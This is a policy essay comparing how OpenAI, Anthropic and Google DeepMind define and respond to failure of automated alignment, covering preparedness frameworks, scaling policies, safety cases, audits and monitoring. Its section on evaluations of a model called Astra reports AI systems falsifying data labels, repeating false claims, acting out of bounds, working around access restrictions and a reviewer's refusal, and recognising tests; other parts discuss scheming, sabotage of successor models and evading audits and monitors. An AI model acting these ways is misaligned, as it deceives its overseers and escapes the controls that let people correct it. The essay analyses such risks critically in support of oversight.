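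OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) promised stronger requirements for what it means to "sufficiently minimize" a risk. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* credits the new version with clearer thinking and with covering misalignment inside the company, which the first version addressed in one sentence. But it calls the new version totally inadequate for misalignment, and objects that the sections on safeguards generally don't specify how sure OpenAI has to be. That objection is correct about the wording, since two reviewers who put the remaining risk at 1% and 10% could both call it sufficiently minimized.

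#### If a competitor goes first

The framework includes an escape clause for competition. If another developer releases a system with High or Critical capability and without comparable safeguards, OpenAI writes that "we could adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require". It first has to confirm rigorously that this has happened, and then meet three conditions:

- The change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
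- OpenAI publicly acknowledges it.
- OpenAI's safeguards remain more protective than the other developer's, and it shares information to prove this.

Rodriguez states the rule as "If someone else cuts corners, we might have to as well." That sentence does not appear in the clause, and it omits all three conditions, which make the clause considerably narrower than a general promise to take competitors into account.

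The clause makes more sense for misuse than for misalignment. If a rival already offers everyone a model that helps design a weapon, a second such model may add little risk. But a rival's scheming AI doesn't make OpenAI's AI less dangerous, and each adds its own risk of disaster. OpenAI should therefore find the first condition very hard to meet when the risk comes from the model itself.

Competitors can also affect the decision even if OpenAI doesn't invoke the escape clause. When the Safety Advisory Group judges whether safeguards are sufficient, it considers the existing risk from other companies' models, among other factors. OpenAI doesn't promise to tell the public when this has changed the result.

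#### The first Critical model

In the 2025 text, OpenAI said that it had no Critical models and that it expected, but did not promise, to update the framework before it had one. In May, OpenAI (2026) still described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of how it manages the most serious risks. On 7 August it concluded that Astra might be Critical. Twelve days later, eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that the company was still preparing another version. The update was therefore later than OpenAI had expected.

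OpenAI said that month that it had stopped only the Astra workloads that didn't yet meet its stricter security requirements. This fits the framework's wording if those requirements count as the Critical standard, but it is a narrower response than "halt further development" suggests on a first reading. OpenAI released Astra 27 days after it first suspected that the model was Critical.

### "An Alien Mind"

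Three days after the release, Pachocki published the essay in which OpenAI comes closest to saying that its alignment work might not succeed. He distinguishes goal alignment, where an AI tries to accomplish the goal it has been set, from value alignment, where it keeps to its principles in unfamiliar or hostile situations. Value alignment matters most in the long run, and he describes how both main ways of training for it can fail.

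One way to make a model behave well is to reward good behaviour while it learns to complete tasks. This often works well on average, but it depends on the training covering enough situations. In the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI's agents followed a rule against manipulating people but broke other limits that they should have inferred. The other way is to have the model learn good values from its initial training text. Heavy training on very hard goals can then weaken those values, because the model learns to redirect its well-meaning thoughts towards whatever completes the task.

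Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, reports progress on both but warns that progress in alignment "may not sufficiently outstrip" progress in general intelligence. This is the failure in which alignment research is too slow. He also expects AI progress to be increasingly limited by how confident OpenAI is in its monitoring, since it can rely less on reading its models' reasoning.

He commits that OpenAI will "unilaterally withhold further scaling as needed". "Unilaterally" means that OpenAI would stop even if its competitors didn't, and the pauses of 2026 make this more believable than it would have been a year earlier. But "as needed" is very vague. Pachocki's warning that no laboratory can responsibly keep scaling at full speed "for much longer" is just as vague, since he gives no date or measurement that would mark the end of that period.

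Other parts of the essay, however, give OpenAI reasons to keep scaling. OpenAI concentrates its research on recursive self-improvement because it believes this is the only way to stay at the frontier. Pachocki adds that he doesn't think the field as a whole should greatly accelerate AI research, especially in the short term. His strongest argument for training much smarter models quickly is that the world will need them for defence against other AI, though he warns against using this argument as an excuse for recklessness. A company that believes it has to stay at the frontier, and that its models protect people, will tend to conclude that it doesn't need to withhold scaling yet.

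This is probably why he wants the companies' voluntary frameworks to become mandatory safety standards for continued development, enforced by independent auditors, governments or international bodies. He hopes for voluntary slowdowns until then. Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, committed OpenAI to working with the US Congress on mandatory safety regulation based on capabilities. Such rules would cover a model that is good at hacking, but they would not necessarily cover a developer whose alignment research had failed unless they also required it to show that a capable model was aligned.

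| Question | 2022 approach | Superalignment (2023) | Preparedness Framework (2025) | *An Alien Mind* (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What counts as failure? | Flawed evaluation; assistants too dangerous to use | Less than very high confidence in the solutions | A Critical capability without sufficient safeguards | Too little confidence in alignment and monitoring |
| What signal shows it? | None named | None in the announcement; Leike named several | Capability tests and a report on safeguards | Alignment tests and monitoring of reasoning |
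| What level is decisive? | None | None | Described for capabilities; none for safeguards | None |
| What action follows? | None named | "Plan appropriately" | Halt further development | Withhold further scaling |
| Who decides? | Not stated | Not stated | OpenAI's leadership, on internal advice | OpenAI |
| Who is told? | Not stated | The public, according to Leike | The public, for major releases | Not stated |

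According to Fortune, OpenAI's other September post says that people still "decide whether to scale, pause, or deploy systems". The statement rules out leaving these decisions to the agents but doesn't specify which people make them.

### What would count as failing a safety case

Pachocki proposes a more structured way to decide. OpenAI would use its increasingly automated research to build safety cases for more capable AIs, one step at a time, and its confidence in safety would limit how far it scaled. A safety case made before a training run has to be a forecast, because the model doesn't exist yet.

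A case that relies on a forecast can fail before the training run begins. Suppose the case requires monitors to catch at least 90% of planted misbehaviour, and they caught 96%, 94% and 91% in three runs of increasing size. All three passed, but the trend points to less than 90% for the next run. The case has failed, and the developer shouldn't start that run. If it waits for a result below 90%, it will already have trained a model that its monitors can't supervise properly.

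The case can also fail partway through, if the model's behaviour falls outside the predicted range. The developer would then stop at the next saved version and find out why before going on. It can even fail afterwards, if someone discovers that an assumption behind several cases was false. The developer then has to reconsider every model those cases cleared, including any now doing alignment research. A useful rule would specify in advance which of these events stops a run, and would count a case as failed if the reviewers can't agree about it.

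OpenAI came close to such a rule in August, when it held back its largest reinforcement learning run to "establish more evidence of alignment before proceeding", according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*. Making alignment evidence a condition for training goes considerably further than the 2022 plan. But almost any favourable result would count as "more evidence", and OpenAI didn't say what result would keep the run on hold.

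OpenAI has also introduced what it calls blocking alignment evaluations, which a model has to pass before staff can use it widely as a coding agent. A period of restricted use comes first. This is the right place for a test, because internal agents would work on the next model's alignment. OpenAI's description of the evaluations doesn't include a pass mark, so outsiders can't tell how hard they are to pass.

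### The evaluators' verdict on Astra

Rodriguez also says that the testers told OpenAI they couldn't tell whether Astra was safe, and that OpenAI released it anyway. The source is OpenAI's system card, where the finding is narrower. One outside group, Apollo Research, ran three-day tests, which Astra often recognised as tests, and concluded that the results were not substantial evidence either way.

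Apollo saw little misbehaviour from Astra. In a simulated research project on the welfare of AI models, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 36 of 100. When the instructions explained the harm false data would do, Astra falsified no labels in 20,000 runs. In some follow-up conversations, however, it repeated its false claims to a person or failed to correct them.

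The AI Security Institute reported mixed results. In its simulated hacking challenges, Astra often asked for permission before acting out of bounds, but in 27% of cases it went ahead after receiving only automated messages. In the test closest to automated alignment, the institute gave Astra safety research to do inside a simulated AI company and found no sabotage, though it warned that it had tested only a small range of bad behaviour.

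OpenAI acknowledged that Astra was substantially harder to monitor than earlier models, but wrote that the model's greater respect for security and safety restrictions made the company "confident in still deploying this model to the wider public". OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) adds that the company now monitors all external use of Astra with tools.

The comparison with Sol is the strongest part of this argument. In one test, an automatic reviewer refused to let the model run a command. Sol tried to get around the refusal in 5% of runs, and Astra never did. In another, Sol worked around warnings and access restrictions in 64% of runs, and Astra did so in 19%. OpenAI built both tests after it had finished training Astra, so Astra can't have learned the answers from them. In realistic office tasks, the rate of harmful or unauthorised outcomes was 18.8% for Sol and 3.4% for Astra. When the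 models had a policy on when to ask for confirmation, the rates were 8.0% and 3.0%.

If customers would otherwise use Sol, replacing it with a model that misbehaves less often could make them safer. But a more capable model can do more damage when it misbehaves. In OpenAI's replay of internal coding tasks, Astra received 47% as many serious flags as Sol. If Astra's average failure did three times as much harm, its total harm would be about 40% higher than Sol's. The comparison also can't show that Astra is safe enough, only that it is better than Sol, whose agents took part in the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI had more evidence than Apollo did, but much of it also came from tests that Astra could sometimes recognise.

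In his 2023 interview, Leike described a situation much like this one as particularly worrying. A company has a model that is probably fine, but some experts are still concerned, and a release would bring in perhaps a billion dollars a week. The company waits a week, the tests are inconclusive, and the experts ask for more time. Filan pointed out that waiting can also reduce safety if the model could be helping with alignment research, and Leike agreed. Leike's solution was to become very good at measuring alignment, which nobody had managed by the time Astra was ready.

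OpenAI could have decided beforehand how it would respond to an inconclusive result. For example, it could have promised that if an outside group couldn't reach a conclusion, it would delay the public release and give the group another month and more realistic tests. Restricted use for defence could have gone ahead in the meantime. The three-day limit was one of the two reasons Apollo gave for its verdict, and it was much easier to change than Astra's ability to recognise a test.

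## How Anthropic's plans treat failure

Anthropic argued in *Core views on AI safety* (2023), published four months before OpenAI announced its Superalignment team, that making advanced AI safe might turn out to be close to impossible. Its position on inconclusive evidence was that it should act as if this may be so "unless we have sufficient evidence that we are not" in that situation. Since then it has published much more about how it measures and reports risk, but it has withdrawn its most definite promise to stop.

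### The three scenarios of 2023

Anthropic didn't know how hard it would be to make advanced AI safe, so it described three kinds of scenario:

- In optimistic scenarios, existing methods such as reinforcement learning from human feedback are already largely sufficient.
- In intermediate scenarios, advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, but a substantial research effort can prevent it.
- In pessimistic scenarios, nobody can control a system that is broadly more capable than people, so nobody should build one.

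In a pessimistic scenario, Anthropic would gather as much evidence as possible that safety techniques cannot prevent a catastrophe. It would also "sound the alarm", so that the world's institutions could prevent the development of dangerous AI. In a "near-pessimistic" scenario, it might instead help halt AI progress while safety research continued.

This is a better account of failure than OpenAI gave in 2022 or 2023, because it describes a failure and two responses. Anthropic also said that being unable to develop better safety techniques would be a key indication that the problem was insoluble, and that its research on measuring safety would let it prove this to others. But it didn't say how much failure would be enough, when that would be judged, or who would judge it.

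Anthropic also warned that signs of a pessimistic scenario may be "sudden and hard to spot", and that the worst scenarios might look like the best ones until very powerful systems exist. Suppose the optimistic, intermediate and pessimistic scenarios are equally likely. Suppose also that a new model would pass every alignment test 90% of the time in the optimistic and pessimistic scenarios, but 50% of the time in the intermediate one, where tests still expose problems. Passing every test would then raise the probability of the pessimistic scenario from 33% to 39%. Anthropic thought that only interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, offered much hope of distinguishing the pessimistic scenario from the optimistic one, and called it a "big, risky bet".

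Readers of a copy on an online forum asked how likely Anthropic considered each scenario and what evidence it was relying on. One author declined to give an official answer, but thought staff views averaged out to a roughly even spread across the scenarios, with little evidence so far to shift them. Given those odds, the author wrote, nobody should create a potentially catastrophic system without very compelling evidence against the pessimistic scenarios.

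The author also suggested that such evidence might come from models that try to deceive people before they are any good at it, since researchers could catch these attempts in small models or early in training. Researchers could also deliberately weaken a model's supervision and watch how misalignment develops as capability grows. These are sensible experiments, but the author didn't name a result that would change Anthropic's course. The company's first goal for a pessimistic scenario was to recognise that it was in one, and at the time it aimed its research more at the optimistic scenarios, where it expected to improve the odds most easily.

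One reader objected that Anthropic planned to keep building larger models in every scenario, even the pessimistic one, where it needed them as evidence for the alarm. The reader thought that a world where the alarm comes in time is very close to one where it comes too late. Anthropic defended this plan in the essay by saying it expected to find compelling evidence about dangerous large models only by working with large models. That may be right, but it makes a stopping condition more necessary, since the company has to recognise the last safe model before training the next one.

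### The promise to pause

In the 2023 essay, Anthropic promised to commit publicly to developing models beyond a certain capability only if it could meet safety standards. Six months later, it published its first Responsible Scaling Policy. According to PC Gamer, the company wrote that its system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures could not keep up. GovAI reports that Anthropic later called the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures that kept the risk acceptable.

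The promise always had an exception. At first, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor scaling so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, so the exception might never have applied. The second version, from October 2024, set a lower bar. Anthropic could loosen its restrictions if even one other developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic would then make the case for regulation to the US government.

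Anthropic also adjusted smaller requirements as they took effect. In 2024 it disclosed that it had finished a round of tests three days after a three-month deadline, and it extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed testing. In May 2025, the month it activated its stricter safeguards, it amended a footnote so that the security standard excluded more kinds of insider threat. Both changes were minor and public, but they show why a developer should promise that changes to its requirements will apply only to later models.

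The requirement closest to automated alignment applied to models that could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only Anthropic researcher. Once a model crossed that threshold, Anthropic had to write an "affirmative case" that identified the main risks from models with misaligned goals and explained how it had reduced them to an acceptable level. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but conceded that ruling this out was getting harder and involved more subjective judgement than it would like. It still published a report on the model's potential for sabotage. Two weeks later, it replaced the whole policy with one that did not include the requirement.

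### Version 3.0

| Situation | Before February 2026 | Since version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic can't put the required safeguards in place | Pause, unless the exception applies | Explain any decision to proceed in a public Risk Report |
| A model can replace an entry-level researcher | Write an affirmative case about misalignment | No separate requirement |
| A model doubles the pace of AI progress | Meet further required safeguards | Pursue the relevant goals in a published Roadmap |
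| Stronger safeguards become desirable | Adopt them, unless competitors lack them | Adopt them if competitors do, or if Anthropic has a clear lead |

The third row is Anthropic's new threshold for automated research, which a model reaches if it could compress two years of progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one. Anthropic recommends that every developer at certain thresholds make a "strong argument" that catastrophic harm won't become significantly more likely, but it doesn't promise to make that argument itself. The old policy would have required an affirmative case for an agent that could do a junior researcher's job while speeding up progress by only 50%. The new policy requires nothing specific for such an agent, though Anthropic's Risk Reports may cover some of the same material.

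Version 3.0 also added a category called "high-stakes sabotage", the risk that a model with access to sensitive systems could manipulate how its successors are trained or deployed. This is the most useful addition for automated alignment. When a model reaches the threshold, Anthropic commits to describing the model's capabilities and how it monitors the model. This gives outsiders some information, but it doesn't stop the model from working on its successor.

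Besides unclear thresholds, the incentive to avoid declaring them, and competition, Anthropic gave another reason for the rewrite: it had concluded that it might be unable to meet the strictest requirements alone. The research organisation RAND, for example, considers security against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible" and likely to require help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have defined its later safety levels to make compliance easy, but thought this would go against the purpose of the policy. In a statement quoted by Firstpost, it also blamed a lack of effective regulation.

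Critics mostly objected that Anthropic had let people believe its promise was firmer than it was. One wrote that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company, like Odysseus tied to the mast. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite of the policy, accepted that Anthropic was responsible for that impression but pointed out that it had always been able to revise the policy. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz asks why any other company should make a commitment that Anthropic couldn't keep.

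GovAI's two analysts disliked the change at first but came to accept it. They saw three options for Anthropic: keep the promise and fall behind, keep it and use the exception, or drop it and explain why. They preferred the last because the second would tempt the company to argue that it was adding little risk. But they also thought Anthropic had lost a credible way to signal that it considered the danger serious. A report in which the company calls the risk unacceptable while defending a release won't have the same effect as a pause.

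Their three options leave out a narrower promise. Anthropic could have kept an unconditional commitment not to use a new model for alignment research until it had written the affirmative case. This would have set the company back much less than a pause on all training, and it would have covered the use of AI that most affects the next safety assessment.

#### Later versions and the Roadmap

Anthropic revised the policy three more times by the end of May 2026. In version 3.1, it clarified that it remains free to pause development whenever it thinks this appropriate, but this does not commit it to pausing. Version 3.2 gave more power to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose Anthropic's board. The Trust can now request outside review of a Risk Report and must approve the reviewers. Version 3.3 mainly revised the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons.

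In November the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had activated part of the policy just before its stock-market listing, according to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026). Activating part of the old policy could have stopped training, whereas crossing the threshold for automated research under the current policy commits the company to working on its Roadmap.

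The Roadmap does contain goals with measures and deadlines. One was to build, by 1 January 2027, an internal method for finding ways past Anthropic's chemical and biological safeguards that matched or beat all the outsiders in its bug bounty programme. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that the company met this goal on 6 October. The goal is well drafted, but it concerns misuse rather than alignment, and Anthropic graded its own result. An early alignment goal was to implement "systematic measures" to ensure that Claude follows its constitution, the document that sets out how it should behave. Anthropic could easily meet that goal by implementing some measures, even if they did not work. The only consequence Anthropic expects from missing a goal is damage to its reputation.

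### What to do when the bumpers keep catching the ball

Anthropic's most direct answer to failed alignment attempts is *Putting up Bumpers* (2025), in which one of its researchers, Sam Bowman, gives his own opinions. Bowman doubts that researchers will understand alignment well enough in time to predict whether a given attempt will succeed, so he wants developers to build many ways of catching a misaligned model and to try again whenever they catch one. He compares these safeguards to the bumpers that keep the ball out of the gutters when a child who can't aim goes bowling.

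The process starts with a pretrained model. The developer trains it to be helpful and honest, then audits it with many methods at once, such as reading its internal features and testing its behaviour in staged scenarios. If an audit finds signs of misalignment, the developer looks for the cause, goes back to an earlier stage of training, changes the method and repeats the audit. A model that passes goes into use under monitoring, which can start the process again. Bowman intends this for models at about the level of human experts, which would do the first important alignment research on their own. (The experiments by Chen and colleagues are an early step in that direction.)

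He also says that if developers using this process are "repeatedly failing in consistent ways", they should change plans and explain as well as they can why alignment seems intractable. But he doesn't say how many failures should prompt the change, what the new plan would be, or who would decide to adopt it.

The number of attempts matters because a model that passes its audits after many failed attempts gives much weaker evidence of alignment than one that passes early. Suppose there is an even chance that alignment is tractable, in which case each attempt has a 50% chance of producing an aligned model. Otherwise, no attempt can succeed. Suppose also that the audits never flag an aligned model and miss 2% of misaligned ones.

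| First pass comes on attempt | Chance that the passing model is misaligned |
|---|---|
| 1 | 6% |
| 4 | 25% |
| 6 | 57% |
| 11 | 98% |

After ten failures, the developer has strong evidence that its methods can't align the model, so a pass on the eleventh attempt is probably one of the audits' rare mistakes. With these numbers, a developer that wants a pass to be more likely right than wrong should stop after five attempts. Real attempts would differ, and a pass from a much improved method would deserve more trust. The developer should still choose its limit before the first audit, because after each failure one more attempt will seem to add little risk.

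The table also leaves out Bowman's own point that each round selects slightly for models that can get past the audits. He thinks a developer with excellent and varied audits might repeat the process thousands of times without much harm, but that with two or three audits and bad luck, even a handful of rounds could be too many.

In a footnote, Bowman gives more specific signs that the audits themselves have stopped working. For example, researchers might find from a model's internals that it is carefully planning how to evade several tests. Or a model might misbehave in a staged scenario while the tools for reading its internals show nothing wrong. These are among the best candidates for a stopping condition that Anthropic's researchers have published, because researchers could observe them before anyone is harmed. Bowman says retraining should not simply go ahead in that case, but doesn't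 say what would have to happen first.

He expects the whole approach to fail eventually. Models much better than people at reasoning may be harder to align, and they may get past the audits in ways no human tester would think of. He hopes that by then automated researchers will have made enough progress to offer other options. His colleague Evan Hubinger also supports automation, but argues in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* that people still have to work on the hard parts themselves. Hubinger has since warned that Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence.

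### From "very low" to "low"

Anthropic also rates the overall risk from misalignment in its models. In 2026 it raised that rating from "very low" to "low". A rising rating could be a useful signal for a failure clause, because the rating draws on all the evidence and Anthropic publishes it on a regular schedule.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) from August supports the rating with eight main claims. One is that severe, unnoticed misalignment that affects a model's behaviour everywhere is "very unlikely". Anthropic bases this claim on its experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately adversarial training, the way it trained the current models, and its tests of their alignment. It considers that each of these four reasons makes such misalignment "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely".

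Four moderate reasons add up to a strong conclusion only if they are fairly independent, and these may not be. Anthropic acknowledges that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes. If they do, its alignment tests would be weaker evidence, and its good experience with earlier models might be too, because it came partly from similar tests.

The words are also hard to convert into numbers. Anthropic thinks its safeguards are "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if this hidden misalignment exists. Suppose that means 60%. If "very unlikely" means 2%, the risk of catastrophe from this source is 0.8%, and if it means 0.1%, the risk is 0.04%. Two readers could agree with every claim in the report and still have risk estimates that differ by a factor of 20.

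The new rating doesn't seem to have triggered anything. None of the commitments GovAI describes depends on it, and Anthropic cited the same risk report in August when it argued that it didn't need to pause. Anthropic's board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust have to approve the report if a decision to proceed rests partly on how much risk Anthropic adds to what competitors already create. That requirement depends on the type of argument, so a higher rating wouldn't trigger it.

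Anthropic could attach a consequence to each rating level. At "low", for example, an outside group might redo the assessment before the next model joins the research, and at the next level up, no new model would join until the rating fell. This would give the company a reason to keep the rating down, so someone outside the company would have to set it. Anthropic had Claude review the August assessment. Such a review can catch mistakes, but it isn't independent, because Claude is also the subject of the report.

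### "We Must Pace the Frontier"

In June 2026 Anthropic supported a pause, but only if "multiple well-resourced labs at or near the frontier, in multiple countries" agreed to stop under the same conditions (Fortune, 2026). The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI* reports that Anthropic also wanted rules on what would start a pause, what would end it and who would oversee it. Such rules would cover most of what a failure clause needs, but Anthropic left them to a future agreement.

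Anthropic's chief executive went further in September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called for companies to improve their models more slowly, for two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The second was that the Hugging Face attack had convinced him that a more capable but no better aligned swarm of agents could do catastrophic damage. He worried that such a swarm might be able to take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months.

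He proposed three steps:

1. Each leading company gives a team of outside evaluators permanent, employee-like access.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed to the first step on its own. Amodei said pacing means that companies take "adequate time" to align and safeguard their models, and that outside evaluators confirm this. He said it doesn't mean halting training. He didn't define "adequate time", so an evaluator would have to decide what it meant or accept the company's view.

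He also explained why he had changed his mind about slowing down. He thought researchers couldn't have done much with extra time in 2023, because models were too weak to deceive or manipulate anyone significantly. Current models show many of the problems that researchers need to study, so another year or two could greatly reduce the risk. This is a good argument for slowing down now, but by the same reasoning, later models will always be more informative than current ones, so a company that relied on this argument could keep postponing a full stop.

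By November, Anthropic had delayed its next pretraining run and begun the 14-day waiting period. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei proposed legislation based on five principles, including speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. He still considered a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", and mentioned only in parentheses that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI can't be built safely.

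In 2023, Anthropic said it would assume that safety might be unachievable until it had enough evidence otherwise. Amodei now assumes that safety is achievable until Anthropic comes to believe otherwise. These positions place the burden of proof on opposite sides, though they don't strictly contradict each other, because a company can take a possibility seriously without stopping. The 2023 essay gives a good reason to prefer its own default, which is that the worst cases may look fine until late.

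| Question | *Core views* (2023) | Scaling policy before 2026 | Scaling policy since version 3.0 | Bumpers (2025) | Amodei's essays (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What counts as failure? | Safety techniques can't prevent a catastrophe | Capabilities ahead of safeguards | No failure that requires a stop | Repeated, consistent failure to align a model | A belief that AI can't be built safely |
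| What signal shows it? | Failure to find better techniques | Capability tests | Risk Reports | Alignment audits | None named |
| What level is decisive? | None | Detailed for early levels only | Set for capabilities; none for overall risk | None | None |
| What action follows? | Sound the alarm, or help halt progress | Pause | Explain the decision to proceed | Change plans | Stop |
| Who decides? | Not stated | Anthropic | Anthropic, with its board and Trust in some cases | Not stated | Anthropic |
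| Who is told? | The world's institutions | The public, in part | The public, with redactions | Other developers and governments | Not stated |

### METR inside Anthropic

Anthropic began to carry out its commitment a month later. It announced on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that a team from METR had started to receive employee-like access and would publish its risk assessments. The team has six people, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Its members have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams.

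Anthropic can't veto METR's findings about risks, incidents or its practices. It can require narrow redactions, and METR can question these in public without revealing what they cover. Customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture remain off limits. Excluding architecture could matter for alignment, because architecture affects how much a model can reason without writing anything down, and therefore how far anyone can trust a monitor that reads its written reasoning.

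Other evaluators get less access than METR. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, is reviewing one chapter of the August risk report and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. A middle tier would let evaluators publish without approval but still give them less access than METR. Reuters had reported earlier the same week that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what evaluators could publish, though a person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had since become more open. Mowshowitz called the original commitment excellent but concluded in December that it had "not entirely survived contact with reality", because the companies also want to protect their intellectual property.

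The arrangement is still an improvement in who finds out about a failure. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes Amodei as saying that embedded evaluators can check "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether a company follows the practices it claims to. Six people with internal access could notice that a safety assessment relied on a test that the model had recognised as a test, which outsiders reading a redacted report would probably miss.

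But METR can't stop anything, and Anthropic chose it. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) doubts that the industry should police itself at all, and points out that Amodei's company was winning the race he wanted to slow. Amodei partly agrees, since he doesn't think anyone should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution. Until there is a law, Anthropic could extend its 14-day waiting period to alignment research and let METR decide whether a new model is ready to join that research.

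## Google DeepMind, other developers and the rules they share

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, also expects AI systems to help align their successors, but it gives them a smaller part in its plan than OpenAI does. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) say they see automation as a way to speed up alignment research, whereas OpenAI treats it as the main aim. They write about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI at least as good as the top 1% of skilled adults at a wide range of non-physical tasks. They leave superintelligence to later research, much of which they expect automated researchers to do.

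### Two lines of defence

The first line of defence is to train an aligned model. People can't reliably judge the work of a system more capable than they are, so other copies of the AI help them. For example, two copies might criticise each other's answers in front of a human judge, so that each points out any subtle flaw the other slips in. The second line of defence is for cases where the first has failed. The developer treats the model like an employee it doesn't trust, restricts what it can reach, and has a cheap monitor pass the most suspicious outputs to more expensive ones.

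The second line of defence is a fallback, because the developer prepares it in advance for a specific failure. But Shah and colleagues explain why it isn't enough for automated alignment. An aligned model will "try its best" to align the next one, while a misaligned model under tight control might do poor alignment research even if it causes no severe harm. Any sabotage would be hard to catch, because new research is hard to verify. Only the first line of defence therefore supports bootstrapping. If that line fails, the developer may avoid a disaster, but it can no longer trust the model that was supposed to align the next one. A failure clause for this plan would need to require that such a model stop doing alignment research, however well the controls are working.

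Shah and colleagues also consider what happens if alignment research falls behind. They expect AI to speed up safety and capabilities research at roughly similar rates at first, because both involve writing experiments and building datasets. If AI later speeds up capabilities research much more than safety research, they write, Google DeepMind may need to invest more in applying AI to safety. They leave the details to future work and don't specify a ratio that would count as falling behind. They don't propose slowing capabilities research, which would also close the gap.

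### Five assumptions

The plan rests on five stated assumptions, which is unusually open for a developer:

- AI developers will keep using today's basic approach, in which computing power, data and better algorithms drive progress.
- AI will not stop improving when it reaches human level.
- Nobody knows when very capable AI will arrive, but 2030 is plausible.
- AI that automates research could make progress accelerate.
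- Capabilities will grow fairly smoothly as computing power, data and research effort grow.

The second, third and fourth are mostly reasons for caution. If AI stalls at human level or arrives late, Google DeepMind will have prepared for a danger smaller or further off than it feared.

Shah and colleagues describe two ways the first assumption could fail. If progress within the current approach slows to a crawl, they say their plan fails "relatively gracefully", because the danger shrinks too. If a new approach replaces the current one, they say many of their plans will no longer be appropriate and they will have to "fundamentally reconsider" them. They state this second failure and their response clearly, but they don't specify how different a new approach would have to be, or whether Google DeepMind would hold off training large models with it until a new plan was ready.

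The fifth assumption matters most because it lets the developer test its methods and discover mistakes as models improve. Shah and colleagues' plan can tolerate sudden gains in capability if they are not too large, too frequent or too general. For instance, a model should not go from complete failure at a task to reliable success in one step. Shah and colleagues use these three limits only to explain what the plan can tolerate, but a developer could turn them into a stopping condition by forecasting each new model's scores and holding the model back if it beat the forecast by a stated margin on many unrelated tests.

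Smooth growth with respect to research effort can still be very fast in calendar time. Shah and colleagues illustrate this with a growth model in which AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of computing power:

dA/dt = θ c^λ A^(λ − β + 1)

A is the efficiency of AI software, c is the computing power and θ is a constant. λ measures how much extra research effort helps, and β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. If r = λ/β is above 1, each doubling of efficiency takes less time than the one before. The best estimate they cite, from computer chess, is 0.83 with a standard error of 0.15. Estimates from several other fields have medians above 1, but none differs from 1 by a statistically significant amount.

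Suppose β is 1 and r is 1.2. Each doubling then takes about 13% less time than the last, so if the first takes six months, the eleventh takes six weeks. A developer that still tests its safeguards every six months would by then go through five doublings, a 32-fold gain, between tests. If r were 0.83, each doubling would take about 12% longer than the last. The model overestimates the speed of progress by leaving out the time that experiments take, and underestimates it by leaving out any growth in computing power. Since nobody knows whether r is above or below 1, a developer would be safer scheduling its tests by capability than by the calendar.

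### The Frontier Safety Framework

Google's commitments are in a separate policy, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026). Version 3.1 appeared on 17 April, and Google DeepMind's *Frontier safety* page still listed it as the latest in late July. Three of its thresholds concern misalignment or AI that speeds up AI research:

| Threshold | When a model reaches it | What Google then requires |
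|---|---|---|
| Stealth and situational awareness | Google can't rule out that the model, without safeguards, would significantly undermine human control | Regular assessments of misalignment risk, and more safeguards if internal use is too risky |
| Research acceleration | Its use has made AI progress substantially faster than historical rates | A safety case before public release or high-risk internal use |
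| Research automation | It can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at about the same cost | The same, with a recommendation of much stronger security |

"High-risk internal use" includes automating machine-learning research, so once a model reaches either of the upper thresholds, Google needs a safety case before using it to automate that research inside the company. This is more than Anthropic's current policy requires. When Google assesses misuse risk, it may consider whether rivals already offer similar models with weaker safeguards, but it doesn't list that factor for misalignment risk.

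The requirement has large gaps, though. Google states twice that the safeguards for these thresholds are required only for release and high-risk internal use, "not further development". A developer with no acceptable safety case for its current model could therefore train a more capable one, provided it judged its security adequate. The first version, from 2024, listed pausing further development as a possible response when a model reached a threshold before its safeguards were ready, but version 3.1 has no such clause.

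Timing is another weakness. Google promises a full assessment of a new model's capabilities before its first external release, but companies often use models internally before then. Google sets earlier "alert thresholds" and can use its own rate of progress to judge whether it is near the upper thresholds. But the acceleration threshold applies only after a model has already sped up AI progress "substantially", which Google doesn't quantify.

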